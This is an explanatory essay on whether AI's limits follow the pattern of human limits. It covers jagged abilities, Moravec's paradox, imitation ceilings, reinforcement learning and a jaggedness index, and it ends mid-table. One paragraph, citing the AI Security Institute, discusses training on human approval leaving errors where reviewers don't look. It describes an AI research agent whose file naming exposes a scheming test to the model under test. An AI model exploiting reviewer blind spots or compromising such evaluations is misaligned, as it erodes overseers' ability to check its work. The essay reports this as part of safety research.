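# Do AI's limits follow the pattern of human limits?

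## How AI's limits could resemble human limits, and how they could differ

People do some mental tasks easily and others badly or not at all, and even the best performers eventually stop improving. Artificial intelligence also has weaknesses and limits, but researchers disagree about whether these occur on the same tasks as people's and at about the same level. If they do, people's sense of what is hard is a fair guide to what AI will manage late or never. Otherwise, relying on that sense will lead people to underestimate AI in some cases and overestimate it in others. The debate is mostly about large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Companies train these models first to predict text, then on work such as coding and mathematics.

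On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step. That is probably more Lean than people have ever written, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026). Independent mathematicians ran the proof through several checkers and confirmed it the next day.

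The other announcement came from METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) included some tasks that call for judgement. METR asked models to design new tests for AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported.

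The contrast is a bit less clear than it looks. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search for the proof and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument, so the proof is evidence of what a mathematician and a model can do together. Plenty of clever people would also fail to design a test that METR's staff could use. The philosophy result is the better comparison because people did the same task.

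### Benchmarks, baselines and profiles

Most of the evidence comes from benchmarks, which are collections of questions or tasks meant to measure an ability. GSM-8K, for instance, has over eight thousand elementary school word problems. In The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell quotes a problem of this kind that researchers at Apple had altered. Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. How many does he have? The answer is 190, since the size of the kiwis doesn't affect the count. The models that the Apple researchers tested did much worse when problems contained such irrelevant details.

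Comparing an AI's score with human ability requires a human baseline, the measured performance of a stated group of people on the same task under stated conditions. The choice of group can change the result, so any claim of "human level" performance needs to specify the group. METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, at which METR predicts that a model will succeed at a stated rate, usually half the time. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that this measure is closer to what a new hire or an outside contractor could get done than to the work of someone who knows the project well. A model with an eight-hour horizon therefore can't necessarily do an experienced employee's day of work.

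Using tests written for people creates another problem. Mitchell points out that the designers of bar exams and IQ tests assume that no test-taker has memorised large parts of the internet. A good score may therefore predict that a person will do well at related work, but not that a model will. She also argues that having one skill is often a sign of having similar skills in people, but not in AI. This claim can be tested, and much of the dispute depends on it.

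Checking whether AI's limits follow the pattern of human limits requires scores on many tasks. Coey's *On Jaggedness* (2026) compares two lists, one of AI skill levels and one of human skill levels, with an entry for each task. Expressing each AI score relative to the human score gives an ability profile. The profile is flat if AI is equally far ahead of people, or equally far behind, on every task. Jaggedness is the unevenness of this profile, which a single index number can summarize.

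### Two questions, four answers

AI's limits could resemble human limits in two ways. Its performance on a task could stop improving near the best human level, or the same tasks could be easy or hard for it, relative to one another, as for people. Either could be true without the other. A system could have trouble with exactly the tasks that people find hard and still become better than anyone at all of them. It could also stop improving near human level on nearly all tasks, but learn them in a very different order from people.

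| | On most tasks, AI stops improving near the best human level | On most tasks, AI stops improving well away from the best human level |
|---|---|---|
| AI finds the same tasks hard as people do | Shared-ceiling picture, in its simplest form | Common-scale picture |
| AI finds other tasks hard | Shared-ceiling picture, in an uneven form | Different-pattern picture |

On the shared-ceiling picture, AI progress slows near the best human level on most tasks. On the common-scale picture, AI finds the same tasks hard as people do and passes human level on them roughly in order of difficulty, starting with the easiest. On the different-pattern picture, AI's limits fall on different tasks from people's, so AI is far above people on some tasks and below them on others at the same time.

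Nobody can observe the height of a limit directly. The METR result shows where some models stood in November 2026, and their successors may do better. Showing that progress on a task has stopped requires a run of scores that has flattened and some reason to think it will stay flat. The pattern of limits is easier to establish, since a single generation of models is enough to compare one task with another. So the evidence on pattern tends to be better, and people who argue about AI's prospects often use it as if it were evidence on height.

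Even people who accept that AI's abilities are uneven disagree about whether this will last. Two drawings from late 2025 illustrate the disagreement. The writer Tomas Pueyo drew human ability as a fixed circle and AI as a lumpy blob that starts inside the circle and grows past it on every side. The data scientist Colin Fraser redrew AI as a spiky star whose points get longer while the gaps between them stay inside the circle. Ethan Mollick, a management professor at the Wharton School, leans towards Fraser's view in One Useful Thing's *The Shape of AI*. His main example is memory. Language models don't learn permanently from new tasks, and if that proves hard to fix, AI may never quite cover everything people do, however good it gets elsewhere.

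If Pueyo is right, Coey argues, AI will be far above people on average by the time it matches them at its worst task. Suppose a skilled person scores 100 on each of three tasks, an AI scores 40, 110 and 300, and the AI's scores all grow in proportion. When its weakest score reaches 100, the others will be 275 and 750. Coey therefore treats worst-case performance as a lagging indicator of human-level AI. The arithmetic depends on the gains being proportional, though, and Fraser's drawing implies that they won't be.

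Fraser later redrew the circle for human ability as a star too. Alberto Romero emphasizes this point in The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Shape of Artificial Intelligence*. He notes that people are very good at reading faces and handling objects, but are bad at probability, slow at arithmetic and short of working memory. Human ability looks round only because people use themselves as the standard. That seems right, and it means that a jagged profile doesn't prove that AI is narrow and people are general. The comparison is still valid because the question is whether AI's limits resemble human ones.

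### Where the idea came from

The idea that different tasks might be hard for machines than for humans is much older than language models. Writers usually trace it to *Mind Children* (1988), a book by the Carnegie Mellon University roboticist Hans Moravec, and call it Moravec's paradox. Computers can fairly easily do things that take adults effort, such as formal reasoning, but have difficulty with things small children do without thinking, such as seeing and grasping.

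Moravec's 1991 essay *The Universal Robot* describes how researchers at MIT and Stanford attached television cameras and robot arms to their computers in the early 1970s. Their reasoning programs already worked about as well and as fast as college freshmen, but the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks, and often failed completely. Moravec ranked that performance well below a six-month-old child's. The gap remained when he wrote the essay, by which time Carnegie Mellon had built desk-sized machines that played chess at the level of the world's top hundred players.

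However, Moravec was comparing separate programs, such as one that reasoned and another that moved an arm, so the paradox was about what engineers could build in each field. The question of whether a single system could be uneven in the same way arose only with general-purpose language models.

The phrase "jagged frontier" comes from an experiment on people who used one of those systems. Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues recruited 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group for *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, released as a working paper in September 2023 and published in *Organization Science* in March 2026. The team first measured how well each consultant worked, then randomly assigned them to one of three conditions: no AI, OpenAI's GPT-4, or GPT-4 with a short introduction to writing prompts.

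Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026) reports how consultants performed on two kinds of assignment. One was product work, in which they thought up ideas, analysed a market and wrote persuasively about the result. The other was a brand strategy case that required them to reconcile figures in a spreadsheet with hints in interview notes. On the product work, consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more subtasks and worked about 25% faster, and graders rated their output about 32% higher. The weaker half of the consultants improved by 31%, compared with 11% for the stronger half.

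On the strategy case, the effect reversed. Without AI, 84.5% of consultants got the right answer, compared with 70.6% of those who used GPT-4 and 60% of those who also had the introduction to prompting. GPT-4 processed the numbers correctly but missed a clue in the interviews, and consultants who trusted its analysis reached the wrong conclusion.

Dell'Acqua and colleagues called the first assignment inside the frontier and the second outside it. They argued that tasks a person finds similarly difficult can fall on opposite sides, with nothing to warn the user. The experiment is weaker evidence about AI's own limits than its fame suggests. It measured people working with a model, so the drop in accuracy reflects both GPT-4's mistake and the consultants' trust in it, and two assignments are too few to map a frontier. GPT-4 also dates from 2023, so its failure on the strategy case doesn't establish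 the limits of current models. The experiment's lasting contribution is the hypothesis that a task's difficulty for people may be a poor guide to its difficulty for AI, even within one job.

### What each picture predicts

The three pictures disagree about things that researchers can measure.

| Observation | Shared-ceiling picture | Common-scale picture | Different-pattern picture |
|---|---|---|---|
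| Item difficulty | AI fails on items that the best people fail on; below that level its order of difficulty may or may not match people's | The more people miss an item, the more often AI misses it | AI misses some items that nearly everyone gets, and solves some that nearly everyone misses |
| Spread of the ability profile | Shrinks as task after task levels off near the best human score | Modest, and the gaps follow human difficulty | Wide, with peaks and gaps that human difficulty does not explain |
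| Success against task length | Falls with length; AI's gains on long tasks dry up near the level of the best people | Falls steadily as human working time rises; better models succeed at longer tasks | Falls at different rates in different fields, and some short tasks still go wrong |
| Progress near human level | Slows there on most tasks | Continues past it | No special slowing there; each task levels off at its own height |
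| Tasks people find easy | AI reaches human level and stays close to it | AI masters them before harder ones | AI still fails some of them after it has mastered much harder ones |

Some of these observations do little to distinguish the three pictures. Under all three, success should fall as tasks get longer, because a longer task gives any solver more chances to go wrong. Only the rate of the fall, and how much it varies between fields, can tell them apart. Steady progress past human level counts against the shared-ceiling picture but is consistent with the other two. Slowing near human level is also hard to interpret, because on a test with a maximum score every solver's results flatten near the top, wherever its real limit lies.

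The common-scale and different-pattern pictures could both be true, with one scale of difficulty for software tasks and different scales in other fields. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed data on 228 software tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that took people longer were generally harder for AI, as the common-scale picture predicts, but difficulty hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes. METR, however, expects time horizons to differ greatly between fields and found that its agents did worse on messier tasks, which seems closer to the different-pattern picture.

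Failures on easy tasks also need careful interpretation, even though they seem to be the clearest evidence that AI's limits differ from human limits. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) tested 18 models on 544 elementary prompts, such as counting the coffee mugs in a photograph that aren't steaming. The top five models got 96% to 98% right in a single try. Their average fell to 85.8% when they got credit only for being right every time, across repeated attempts and four closely related prompts.

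Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. A defender of the common-scale picture can call these errors slips of the sort that people also make, but slips ought to be more scattered. A defender of the shared-ceiling picture can say that AI is still progressing unevenly towards human level. The researchers kept a starting prompt only if at least one of five models had failed it at least once in four tries, so although the exam is good evidence that such failures exist, it is poor evidence of how common they are among all the things people find easy.

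## Why the limits might match or differ

Test scores show where current models fail but not why, and without knowing the cause, it's hard to say whether later models will fail in the same places. Most of the causes researchers propose involve training. Models learn from human writing and feedback, which could give them human limits. But they also learn from far more data than any person sees, and they can practise some tasks millions of times and others hardly at all.

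### Imitation and the wisdom of crowds

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict text written mostly by humans, so it begins as an imitator. It therefore seems unable to surpass the people it learned from. This idea, the imitation ceiling, is the simplest argument for the shared-ceiling picture.

Under some conditions, a model that imitates experts provably can't have a higher expected score than the best of them. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) considered a group of experts who answer the same kinds of questions, and a model that gives each answer exactly as often as the group does. The model's expected score is then the average of the experts' scores, which can't exceed the best expert's score.

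But a model doesn't have to give each answer as often as its sources do. It assigns a probability to every possible next word, and a setting called temperature controls how it chooses among them. At a temperature of 1, it picks each word with the probability it assigned. Close to 0, it almost always picks the most probable word. When the probabilities reflect how many experts would give each answer, a low temperature makes the model almost always give the experts' most common answer.

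A model that learned only from human experts can outperform each of them by giving their majority answer. Suppose three experts each get 70% of a set of yes-or-no questions right and make their errors independently. All three are right on 0.7³ = 34.3% of the questions, and exactly two are right on 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 44.1%, so the majority is right on 78.4%. The advantage shrinks if the experts make the same errors, and reverses if they are usually wrong.

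| How the experts err | Each expert's score | Vote of three | Vote of very many |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 70% | 78.4% | Near 100% |
| All miss the same 20% of questions and err independently on the rest | 70% | 76.6% | Near 80% |
| All miss exactly the same questions | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Independently, but more often wrong than right | 40% | 35.2% | Near 0% |

Averaging can't remove an error that nearly everyone makes, because that error wins the vote.

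Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on chess. They trained three models on text records of games from the website Lichess, one on games by players rated up to 1000, one up to 1300 and one up to 1500. The models learned to predict the next character of the record without seeing a board or the rules. At a temperature of 0.001, the 1000 and 1300 models both played at a rating of around 1500, well above anyone in their training data. Most of the improvement came from a small number of positions, which fits the voting explanation. Weak players blunder at different moments, so a vote filters the blunders out.

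The 1500 model didn't outperform the players it learned from. Zhang and colleagues suspect that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but that more than random mistakes separates a 1500-rated player from a 2000-rated one. The stronger players' moves were also less varied, so taking a vote among them helps less. The researchers warn that the effect only removes errors and isn't evidence that a model can find solutions beyond human experts.

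A model that imitates people can also surpass them by means other than voting. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, point out that lawyers write more about law than other people do, so a model can learn law mainly from lawyers and cryptography mainly from cryptographers. It can also combine facts that only one person knows with facts that only another knows to answer a question that neither could.

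Abreu and colleagues ran experiments with made-up facts and simulated experts. In one, each of 100 experts knew only 20% of the facts, yet the model that learned from them got over 80% right. This worked because the wrong answers were random, so about twenty experts agreed on the truth while the other eighty gave many different wrong answers. Real people's errors are less random, and the researchers acknowledge that non-experts often share misconceptions. Pure imitation can therefore make a model more accurate than any individual it learns from, but it has trouble with whatever people collectively get wrong.

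### Training without human examples

Developers no longer rely on imitation alone. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) describes how "reasoning" models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 are trained. After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a problem, a person or program scores them, and training makes the choices in high-scoring attempts more likely.

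If a program can score the answers, for instance by running code or checking a proof, nobody needs to have solved the problem before. Shared human errors also matter less, because the score depends on the result, not on how many people would agree with it. In *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities*, the journalist Timothy Lee (2026) gives the example of AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that became superhuman at Go, chess and shogi by playing millions of games against itself.

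This defeats the imitation ceiling as a general argument about the height of AI's limits, but it doesn't settle their pattern, since language models still start from human text and may keep human habits. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) gives some reason to think that they do. When a pretrained model was solving competition mathematics problems, the researchers improved its accuracy by replacing its words at a few points with those that a version with reinforcement learning would have chosen. Some of the new words signalled reflection, such as "Wait", but inserting more of them by fixed rules didn't produce the same gain. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning may make a model better at detecting when its reasoning has gone wrong. On that reading, the model already had much of the skill after pretraining.

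A much broader comparison suggests the opposite. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, collected nearly 26 million responses from 208,021 participants in psychology experiments and measured how well models predict what each participant did, including their mistakes. Models were worse at this after post-training, which is all the training that follows pretraining. The drop was 0.14 standard deviations for reasoning models and 0.11 for models trained to follow instructions. Across four generations of Alibaba's Qwen models, the drop grew from 0.02 to 0.16, even though the pretrained versions became more human-like.

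Those effects are small, and predicting people's responses isn't the same as finding the same tasks hard. But their direction is consistent with imitation making models more human-like and later training making them less so. Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur, a model with further training on human behaviour. It became 0.28 standard deviations more human-like even on tasks outside that training, so whether later training makes models less human-like depends on what developers train for.

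### What graders miss

Many tasks have no automatic check, so developers ask people to rate answers and train models to give answers that people rate highly. This could also limit models, because a grader can't reward a correct answer over a wrong one if the two look equally good.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute develop this argument for AI safety research in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026). They argue that training on human approval removes the errors that reviewers notice, so the remaining errors are concentrated where reviewers are least likely to look. People can share a mistaken belief for a long time. Nineteenth-century physicists, for example, widely believed in the aether, a substance that supposedly carried light waves, and a model trained on their approval would presumably have defended it.

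However, judging work is often easier than producing it. Many people who couldn't design a bridge can tell when one has collapsed. So a ceiling set by human judgement can be well above the best human performance, especially when results become visible later. Developers may also be able to raise that ceiling. Bowkis and colleagues discuss breaking a hard judgement into easier ones, and training AI on tasks that people can grade in the hope that the skill carries over to tasks they can't. They think both methods face unsolved problems.

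Even if graders impose a ceiling, AI's errors may not follow a human pattern. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI research agents to make mistakes that reviewers miss because no person would make them. For instance, an agent might save a test for hidden aims in a file called "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model taking it. If Bowkis and colleagues are right, the grader argument supports only the uneven form of the shared-ceiling picture.

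### One world, different learners

A more optimistic argument for a common pattern is that people and models learn about the same world, so they should find many of the same things difficult. Any solver will struggle to search a huge number of possible solutions, and none can reliably foresee unpredictable events. In The Yale Review, Melanie Mitchell quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who said in 2023 that a network learning to predict text is also learning a model of the world that produced it.

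Mitchell doubts that this model resembles ours. People have bodies, look for information and change things to see what happens, while a language model in pretraining only predicts. She takes the strange errors of AI systems as evidence that any world models they have differ from human ones. That is reasonable, although we can't tell from errors alone whether a model has learned the wrong thing or failed to use what it has learned. The argument from a shared world also leaves out how much the conditions of learning differ.

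In *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (2020), the Princeton psychologist and computer scientist Thomas Griffiths traces many features of human thought to limits on time, computation and communication.

A human lifetime lasts less than a million hours, which limits how much experience a person can learn from. Someone who needed thousands of examples to recognise a tiger would die before seeing that many. People therefore need strong built-in expectations that let them learn from little data. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, learned from over 400 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A person speaking 150 words a minute would need more than 5,000 years to say that much.

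People have limited computation because each person has one brain of fixed capacity, so they have to break problems into parts. Griffiths illustrates this with the Rubik's cube. Computers have found the shortest solution from every starting position, which never takes more than 20 moves, but these solutions have little structure and fill a gigantic table. The fastest human solvers take about 50 moves, using methods that fit in a short booklet and set intermediate goals, such as completing one side.

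People also can't copy the contents of one brain into another. Language, teaching and institutions such as scientific journals partly make up for this. A machine can copy what it has learned directly into another machine, so Griffiths sees no reason for machines to need the same arrangements.

This is a good explanation of why machine abilities need not look human, but it's not much help in predicting which tasks will be hard for machines. Griffiths expects human and machine abilities to be more alike where machines face human constraints, such as when software has to adapt quickly to a new user. Language models complicate the comparison because they learn from text by people who had all three limits. For example, reasoning models break problems into steps, which is one of the habits Griffiths derives from limited computation.

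### Traces of next-word prediction

*Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023), which Griffiths co-wrote, applies this way of thinking to language models and makes more specific predictions. It compares the models to Clark's nutcracker, a bird that hides thousands of seeds and has a better spatial memory than related birds that rely less on hidden food. If the need to find those seeds can explain the bird's memory, the task a language model was trained on may explain its abilities. Models learn by predicting internet text, so they should do better when the correct answer is a likely piece of text, even when likelihood is irrelevant to the task they are given.

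In one test, GPT-4 had to decode messages written in a cipher that moves every letter a fixed number of places through the alphabet. It decoded 51% correctly when the answer was a likely sequence of words, but only 13% when it was an unlikely one. When it had to reverse the order of a list of words, its accuracy was 97% if the result was a likely sentence and 53% if it wasn't.

GPT-4 also did better on more common tasks. It could multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. But when asked to multiply 328 by 7/5 and add 31, it answered 457.6 instead of 490.2. The two formulas require almost the same work, so a person doing the arithmetic on paper would have little reason to find one much harder. Not all of these effects are unique to AI, though, since people would probably also find a sensible sentence easier to decode than a jumble of words.

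GPT-4 is now an old model, and reinforcement learning might have removed these effects from newer ones. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) repeated some of the tests on an early version of o1. The gap between common and rare tasks mostly disappeared, but it came back on harder versions, such as sorting words that all began with the same letter into reverse alphabetical order. Accuracy still depended heavily on how likely the answer was. On the cipher, o1 was right 47% of the time for the least likely answers and 92% for the most likely. It also tended to write longer reasoning before giving an unlikely answer.

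Reinforcement learning therefore weakened the effects of pretraining without eliminating them. The o1 results are two years old and don't establish how large these effects are in current models. But they suggest that a model's difficulties can reflect its whole training history, including stages that have little to do with the task.

### A model that can't solve the easiest puzzle

The link between training and uneven ability is easiest to see in a model small enough for one person to build. In *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities*, Aatish Bhatia (2026) trained such a model to solve the 15 puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles around a four-by-four grid until they are in order. He invented a language with 17 symbols, one for each tile, one for the empty square and one to mark the end. Each "sentence" describes a scrambled board and then lists the moves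 that solve it.

Bhatia generated a million random puzzle boards, had an ordinary algorithm solve them, and trained a small GPT, the type of network behind ChatGPT, to predict the next symbol. The model had no other training. It then solved all but two of 3,000 random test boards. It can't have memorised the solutions, since the puzzle has more than ten trillion arrangements and the test boards were new to it.

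Then he gave it a board that was one move from being solved. The model made a few moves and lost by trying to move a tile that couldn't move. It failed in the same way on a board that was already solved, where it only had to produce the end symbol. In both cases, the model had given its first wrong move a probability of over 97%.

The cause is that random boards are almost never easy. Only about one in three million is within 20 moves of being solved, so a million training boards probably included none. The training data had plenty of final moves, because every solution ends with an almost solved board, but they came only after a long series of other moves, not straight after the description of a starting board.

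A board that is one move from solved is the easiest kind for a person. Bhatia's model became less accurate as boards got easier in this sense, which is the reverse of what the common-scale picture predicts. How hard a board was for the model depended on how well the training data covered it.

The example shows that ordinary training can produce such a reversal, but not that such training explains the failures of commercial models, which learn from far more varied data. The reversal also seems easy to fix, probably by adding enough easy boards to the training data. But with a commercial model, someone first has to notice the gap, and the people who write the training tasks may not think to include something that seems too easy to need practice.

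### Where checking is cheap

Reinforcement learning suggests another way to predict the pattern of AI's limits. Models should improve fastest on verifiable tasks, whose results are quick, cheap and reliable to check. In July 2025, the AI researcher Jason Wei argued in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He also predicted that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify.

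Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, made much the same argument that November. In his view, verifiability matters because it determines how far a model can practise. He said that to practise, a model must be able to start again after an attempt, make a great many attempts, and receive a reward for good ones (quoted in Willison, 2025).

How hard a task is for people plays almost no part in this. A competent person needs far less effort to score a philosophical argument than to prove the Riemann hypothesis, but a computer can check only the proof. The November 2026 results on those two tasks are what Wei and Karpathy would have predicted.

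They don't prove the explanation, though, because AI companies have also put a great deal of money and effort into mathematics and code, which may account for some of the progress there. Easy checking also isn't always enough, since a model that never finds a correct answer never gets a reward to learn from. And people can sometimes make a hard-to-check task easier to verify. Wei's example is a request to name a Dutch football player, which is easier to grade with a list of famous ones at hand.

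### From practice to real work

Even a task with a clear result is hard to learn from practice that doesn't resemble the real task. Roboticists call the difference between a simulation and the world it represents the sim-to-real gap. Lee uses this gap to explain why AI has transformed programming and mathematics but not law, architecture or sales.

The robotics company Figure taught a robot to walk in simulation, and the real robot could then walk without further changes. Hammering a nail is harder to teach this way because a hammer, unlike the floor, shifts in the robot's hand, and a robot trained in a slightly inaccurate simulation may learn a technique that fails in reality. Writing code and formal proofs is more like walking, because the same rules apply in training and in use.

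Lee thinks office work has this gap too, even though most of it happens on computers. Nearly every white-collar job involves other people and events outside the office, and nobody knows how to simulate those well. Unlike many people, he therefore doesn't expect AI to cause massive disruption in other professions in 2027 or 2028.

His argument explains why some skills are slow and expensive to train, but it doesn't imply a fixed limit on them. Companies can still pay people to demonstrate a task, or release an imperfect system and let it learn on the job. AI's modest effect on other professions is also ambiguous evidence, because firms may be slow to adopt tools that already work.

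Helen Toner's October 2025 talk *Taking Jaggedness Seriously* gives several more reasons to expect AI to remain uneven. Toner works at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, and one of her examples is a colleague who manages the centre's finances. The job requires knowing which of the university's guidance documents are out of date, whom to ask for an exception, and how to stay on good terms with that person. None of this is especially intellectual, but it would be difficult to put it all into a prompt, whereas a codebase is already text.

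Toner also expects AI to be less useful where someone is trying to trick it, as in military work, than in a laboratory where everyone wants it to succeed. Physical work is another obstacle, even in jobs that seem purely mental. Her husband, a chemist, once had a senior colleague who could in principle have advised him over video. She finds it hard to imagine an AI giving equally good advice without that colleague's decades of tinkering with equipment.

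Toner doesn't claim that any of these obstacles is permanent. She says AI could eventually surpass people at most or all things, but at some much earlier than others. Some people she has talked to expect this unevenness to disappear sooner, because they think AI will automate AI research and then fix its own weaknesses. Toner accepts that they may be right. But automated researchers would still need some way to tell whether a model had become better at tasks that are hard to check.

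The strongest argument that AI's abilities will become more even is that skills may transfer from one kind of task to another. Ajeya Cotra, who studies the risks of AI, discusses this possibility with Arvind Narayanan in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation from 2025. She asks whether models could train mostly on games, code and simulations, where data is easy to collect, and become so good at learning that they pick up messier work from little experience. If so, AI companies could fill many gaps in their models' abilities at once, without building separate training for each.

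Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, replies that AI will often have to learn such work inside real organisations, where learning takes time and mistakes can do serious harm. But he accepts that strong transfer from games to open-ended tasks would count against his view. Such transfer would be hard to measure. Cotra points out that outsiders don't know what went into a model's training, so they can't easily tell whether it has carried a skill over or practised the task itself.

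## Measuring an AI's abilities against people's

To measure how uneven, or "jagged", an AI's abilities are by human standards, researchers have to choose a set of tasks, the people to compare it with, a common scale for the scores and a way to summarise the result. Each choice can make the same model look more or less jagged. In January 2026, Morris, Altman and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a standard method in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*. They compare the options for each choice and work through an example.

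### Choosing the tasks

One way to compare an AI with people is to use a list of mental abilities, such as reasoning, memory and perception. Psychologists have drawn up such lists for people. The best known, from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, has about ten to twenty broad categories, enough to show an AI's strengths and weaknesses but few enough to fit on one chart. Using a ready-made list also makes it harder for researchers to pick tasks that suit their argument.

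However, psychologists developed these categories by studying how people differ from one another. A test that nearly every adult passes doesn't show those differences, so the categories may leave out the skill it measures, even though some of AI's strangest failures are on tasks of this kind. Morris and colleagues add that human categories could also leave out skills that only machines have. They share Mitchell's concern that a model that scores well on such tests may not do as well at real work.

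A list of practical skills, such as coding and writing, is easier to relate to work, and many of these skills already have benchmarks. But it's hard to decide how many skills to include. One American database of occupations lists 232 work activities, and a European one lists about 14,000 skills. Anyone who tests a model on five of them has to justify that selection.

Researchers could also use the tasks that people give to AI. That may be the best choice for estimating economic effects, but seems a poor choice for finding AI's limits, because people presumably stop giving AI the tasks it keeps failing. These tasks would also change whenever AI improved, so scores from different years would be hard to compare.

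### Choosing the people

Suppose average adults score 40 on a test, with a standard deviation of 15, and experts score 80, with a standard deviation of 10. The standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average. An AI that scores 70 is two standard deviations above average adults and one below experts. It is fair to call the AI either better or worse than people, depending on the comparison group.

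Ordinary adults are the natural comparison for everyday tasks, and a large sample of them gives a reliable average and spread of scores. On specialised tasks, most of them can only guess, so outscoring them is weak evidence of ability. Experts are a better comparison there, especially for judging whether AI could do a job or help someone do something dangerous. But even specialists answering questions in their own field average only about 70% on GPQA Diamond, a benchmark of PhD-level science questions.

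The shared-ceiling picture is about the best human level, so testing it requires comparing the AI with the best individual or team. But a record depends on how many people have tried, and a single record-holder provides no spread of scores to measure the AI against. The best person also differs from task to task, so an AI that has to match the world's best mathematician on one test and the best translator on another is held to a standard that no single person meets.

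A team with computers, reference books and time to check its work sets a higher standard still, and probably the most relevant one for an employer thinking of replacing the team. But then the AI should have tools too, and the result will depend partly on how well the team is organised. Morris and colleagues keep things simple by comparing a model on its own with unaided people, though they accept that tools could substantially change how both perform.

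Whichever group researchers choose, they should use it for every task in the profile. Otherwise, a peak may only mean that the AI was compared with less skilled people on that task.

Researchers who compare AI with people often test whoever is easy to recruit. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, complain that many human baselines come from graduate students, colleagues or online workers. They cite a review that found small samples, different questions for people and models, and no estimates of uncertainty.

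Romero and colleagues propose comparing AI with everyone in the world instead. Nobody can test the whole world, so they asked language models to estimate how its population would do on a question, given how a known group did. To check whether the models can do this, the researchers gave them one subgroup's results and asked them to estimate the results of all participants. On a set of reasoning puzzles, the estimates were off by 3 to 4 percentage points on average.

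On TIMSS, an international school test in mathematics and science, the estimates were off by 12 to 16 points. Their correlation with the true results was only about 0.5 to 0.7, compared with about 0.83 for the subgroups' unadjusted scores, so for that test it would have been better not to adjust the scores. The world's population probably differs from the test-takers much more than one group of test-takers differs from the rest, so these estimates aren't yet a reliable baseline.

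### The jaggedness index

A benchmark score of 75% and a contest score of 14 out of 15 aren't on the same scale. Morris and colleagues convert both to z-scores, which count how many human standard deviations a model is above or below the human average. They also clip the result at a limit C, such as 3, so that no single task can count for too much:

z′ = max(−C, min(C, (x − μ) / σ))

Here x is the model's score, μ is the average of the human group and σ is that group's standard deviation. The jaggedness index, J, is the standard deviation of the clipped scores across all N tasks:

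J = √[ (1/N) × Σ(z′ − average z′)² ]

J is 0 for a flat profile and can't be larger than C.

The example uses two versions of Google's Gemini and two tests. AIME 2025 is a mathematics contest with 15 questions, and ARC-AGI-1 consists of abstract visual puzzles.

| | Human average | Human standard deviation | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025, score | 6.24 | 3.5 | 13.20 | 14.25 |
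| AIME 2025, z-score | | | 1.99 | 2.29 |
| ARC-AGI-1, score | 64.2% | 22.8 points | 41% | 75% |
| ARC-AGI-1, z-score | | | −1.02 | 0.47 |
| Average z-score | | | 0.49 | 1.38 |
| J | | | 1.50 | 0.91 |

For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the mathematics score is (13.20 − 6.24) / 3.5 = 1.99, and the puzzle score is (41 − 64.2) / 22.8 = −1.02. With only two tasks, J is half the difference between the two scores, or 1.50. The same calculation for Gemini 3 Pro gives 0.91. On these tests, the newer model is stronger and its abilities are more even.

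The example illustrates the method, but two tasks are too few to establish a trend. The entire fall in J came from the puzzles, since Gemini's lead in mathematics grew slightly. The two human baselines also come from different groups. The mathematics baseline is from people who took the contest, whom Morris and colleagues count as experts, while the puzzle baseline is from people in general. Compared with average adults, both models would probably have reached the limit of 3 in mathematics, and J would then be 2.01 for the older model and 1.26 for the newer one.

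The tests' maximum scores can also make J misleading. A perfect result is a z-score of 2.50 on AIME 2025 and 1.57 on ARC-AGI-1, so a model that got everything right on both would have a J of 0.47, a number that depends only on the human scores. As models approach full marks, J has to approach 0.47, even if one of their abilities is still improving much faster than the other. A falling J could therefore look like support for the shared-ceiling picture when the tests have only become too easy.

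Clipping can hide a large lead in a similar way. Suppose a model has z-scores of −1, 1 and 3 on three tasks.

| Change to the profile | Scores after clipping at 3 | J |
|---|---|---|
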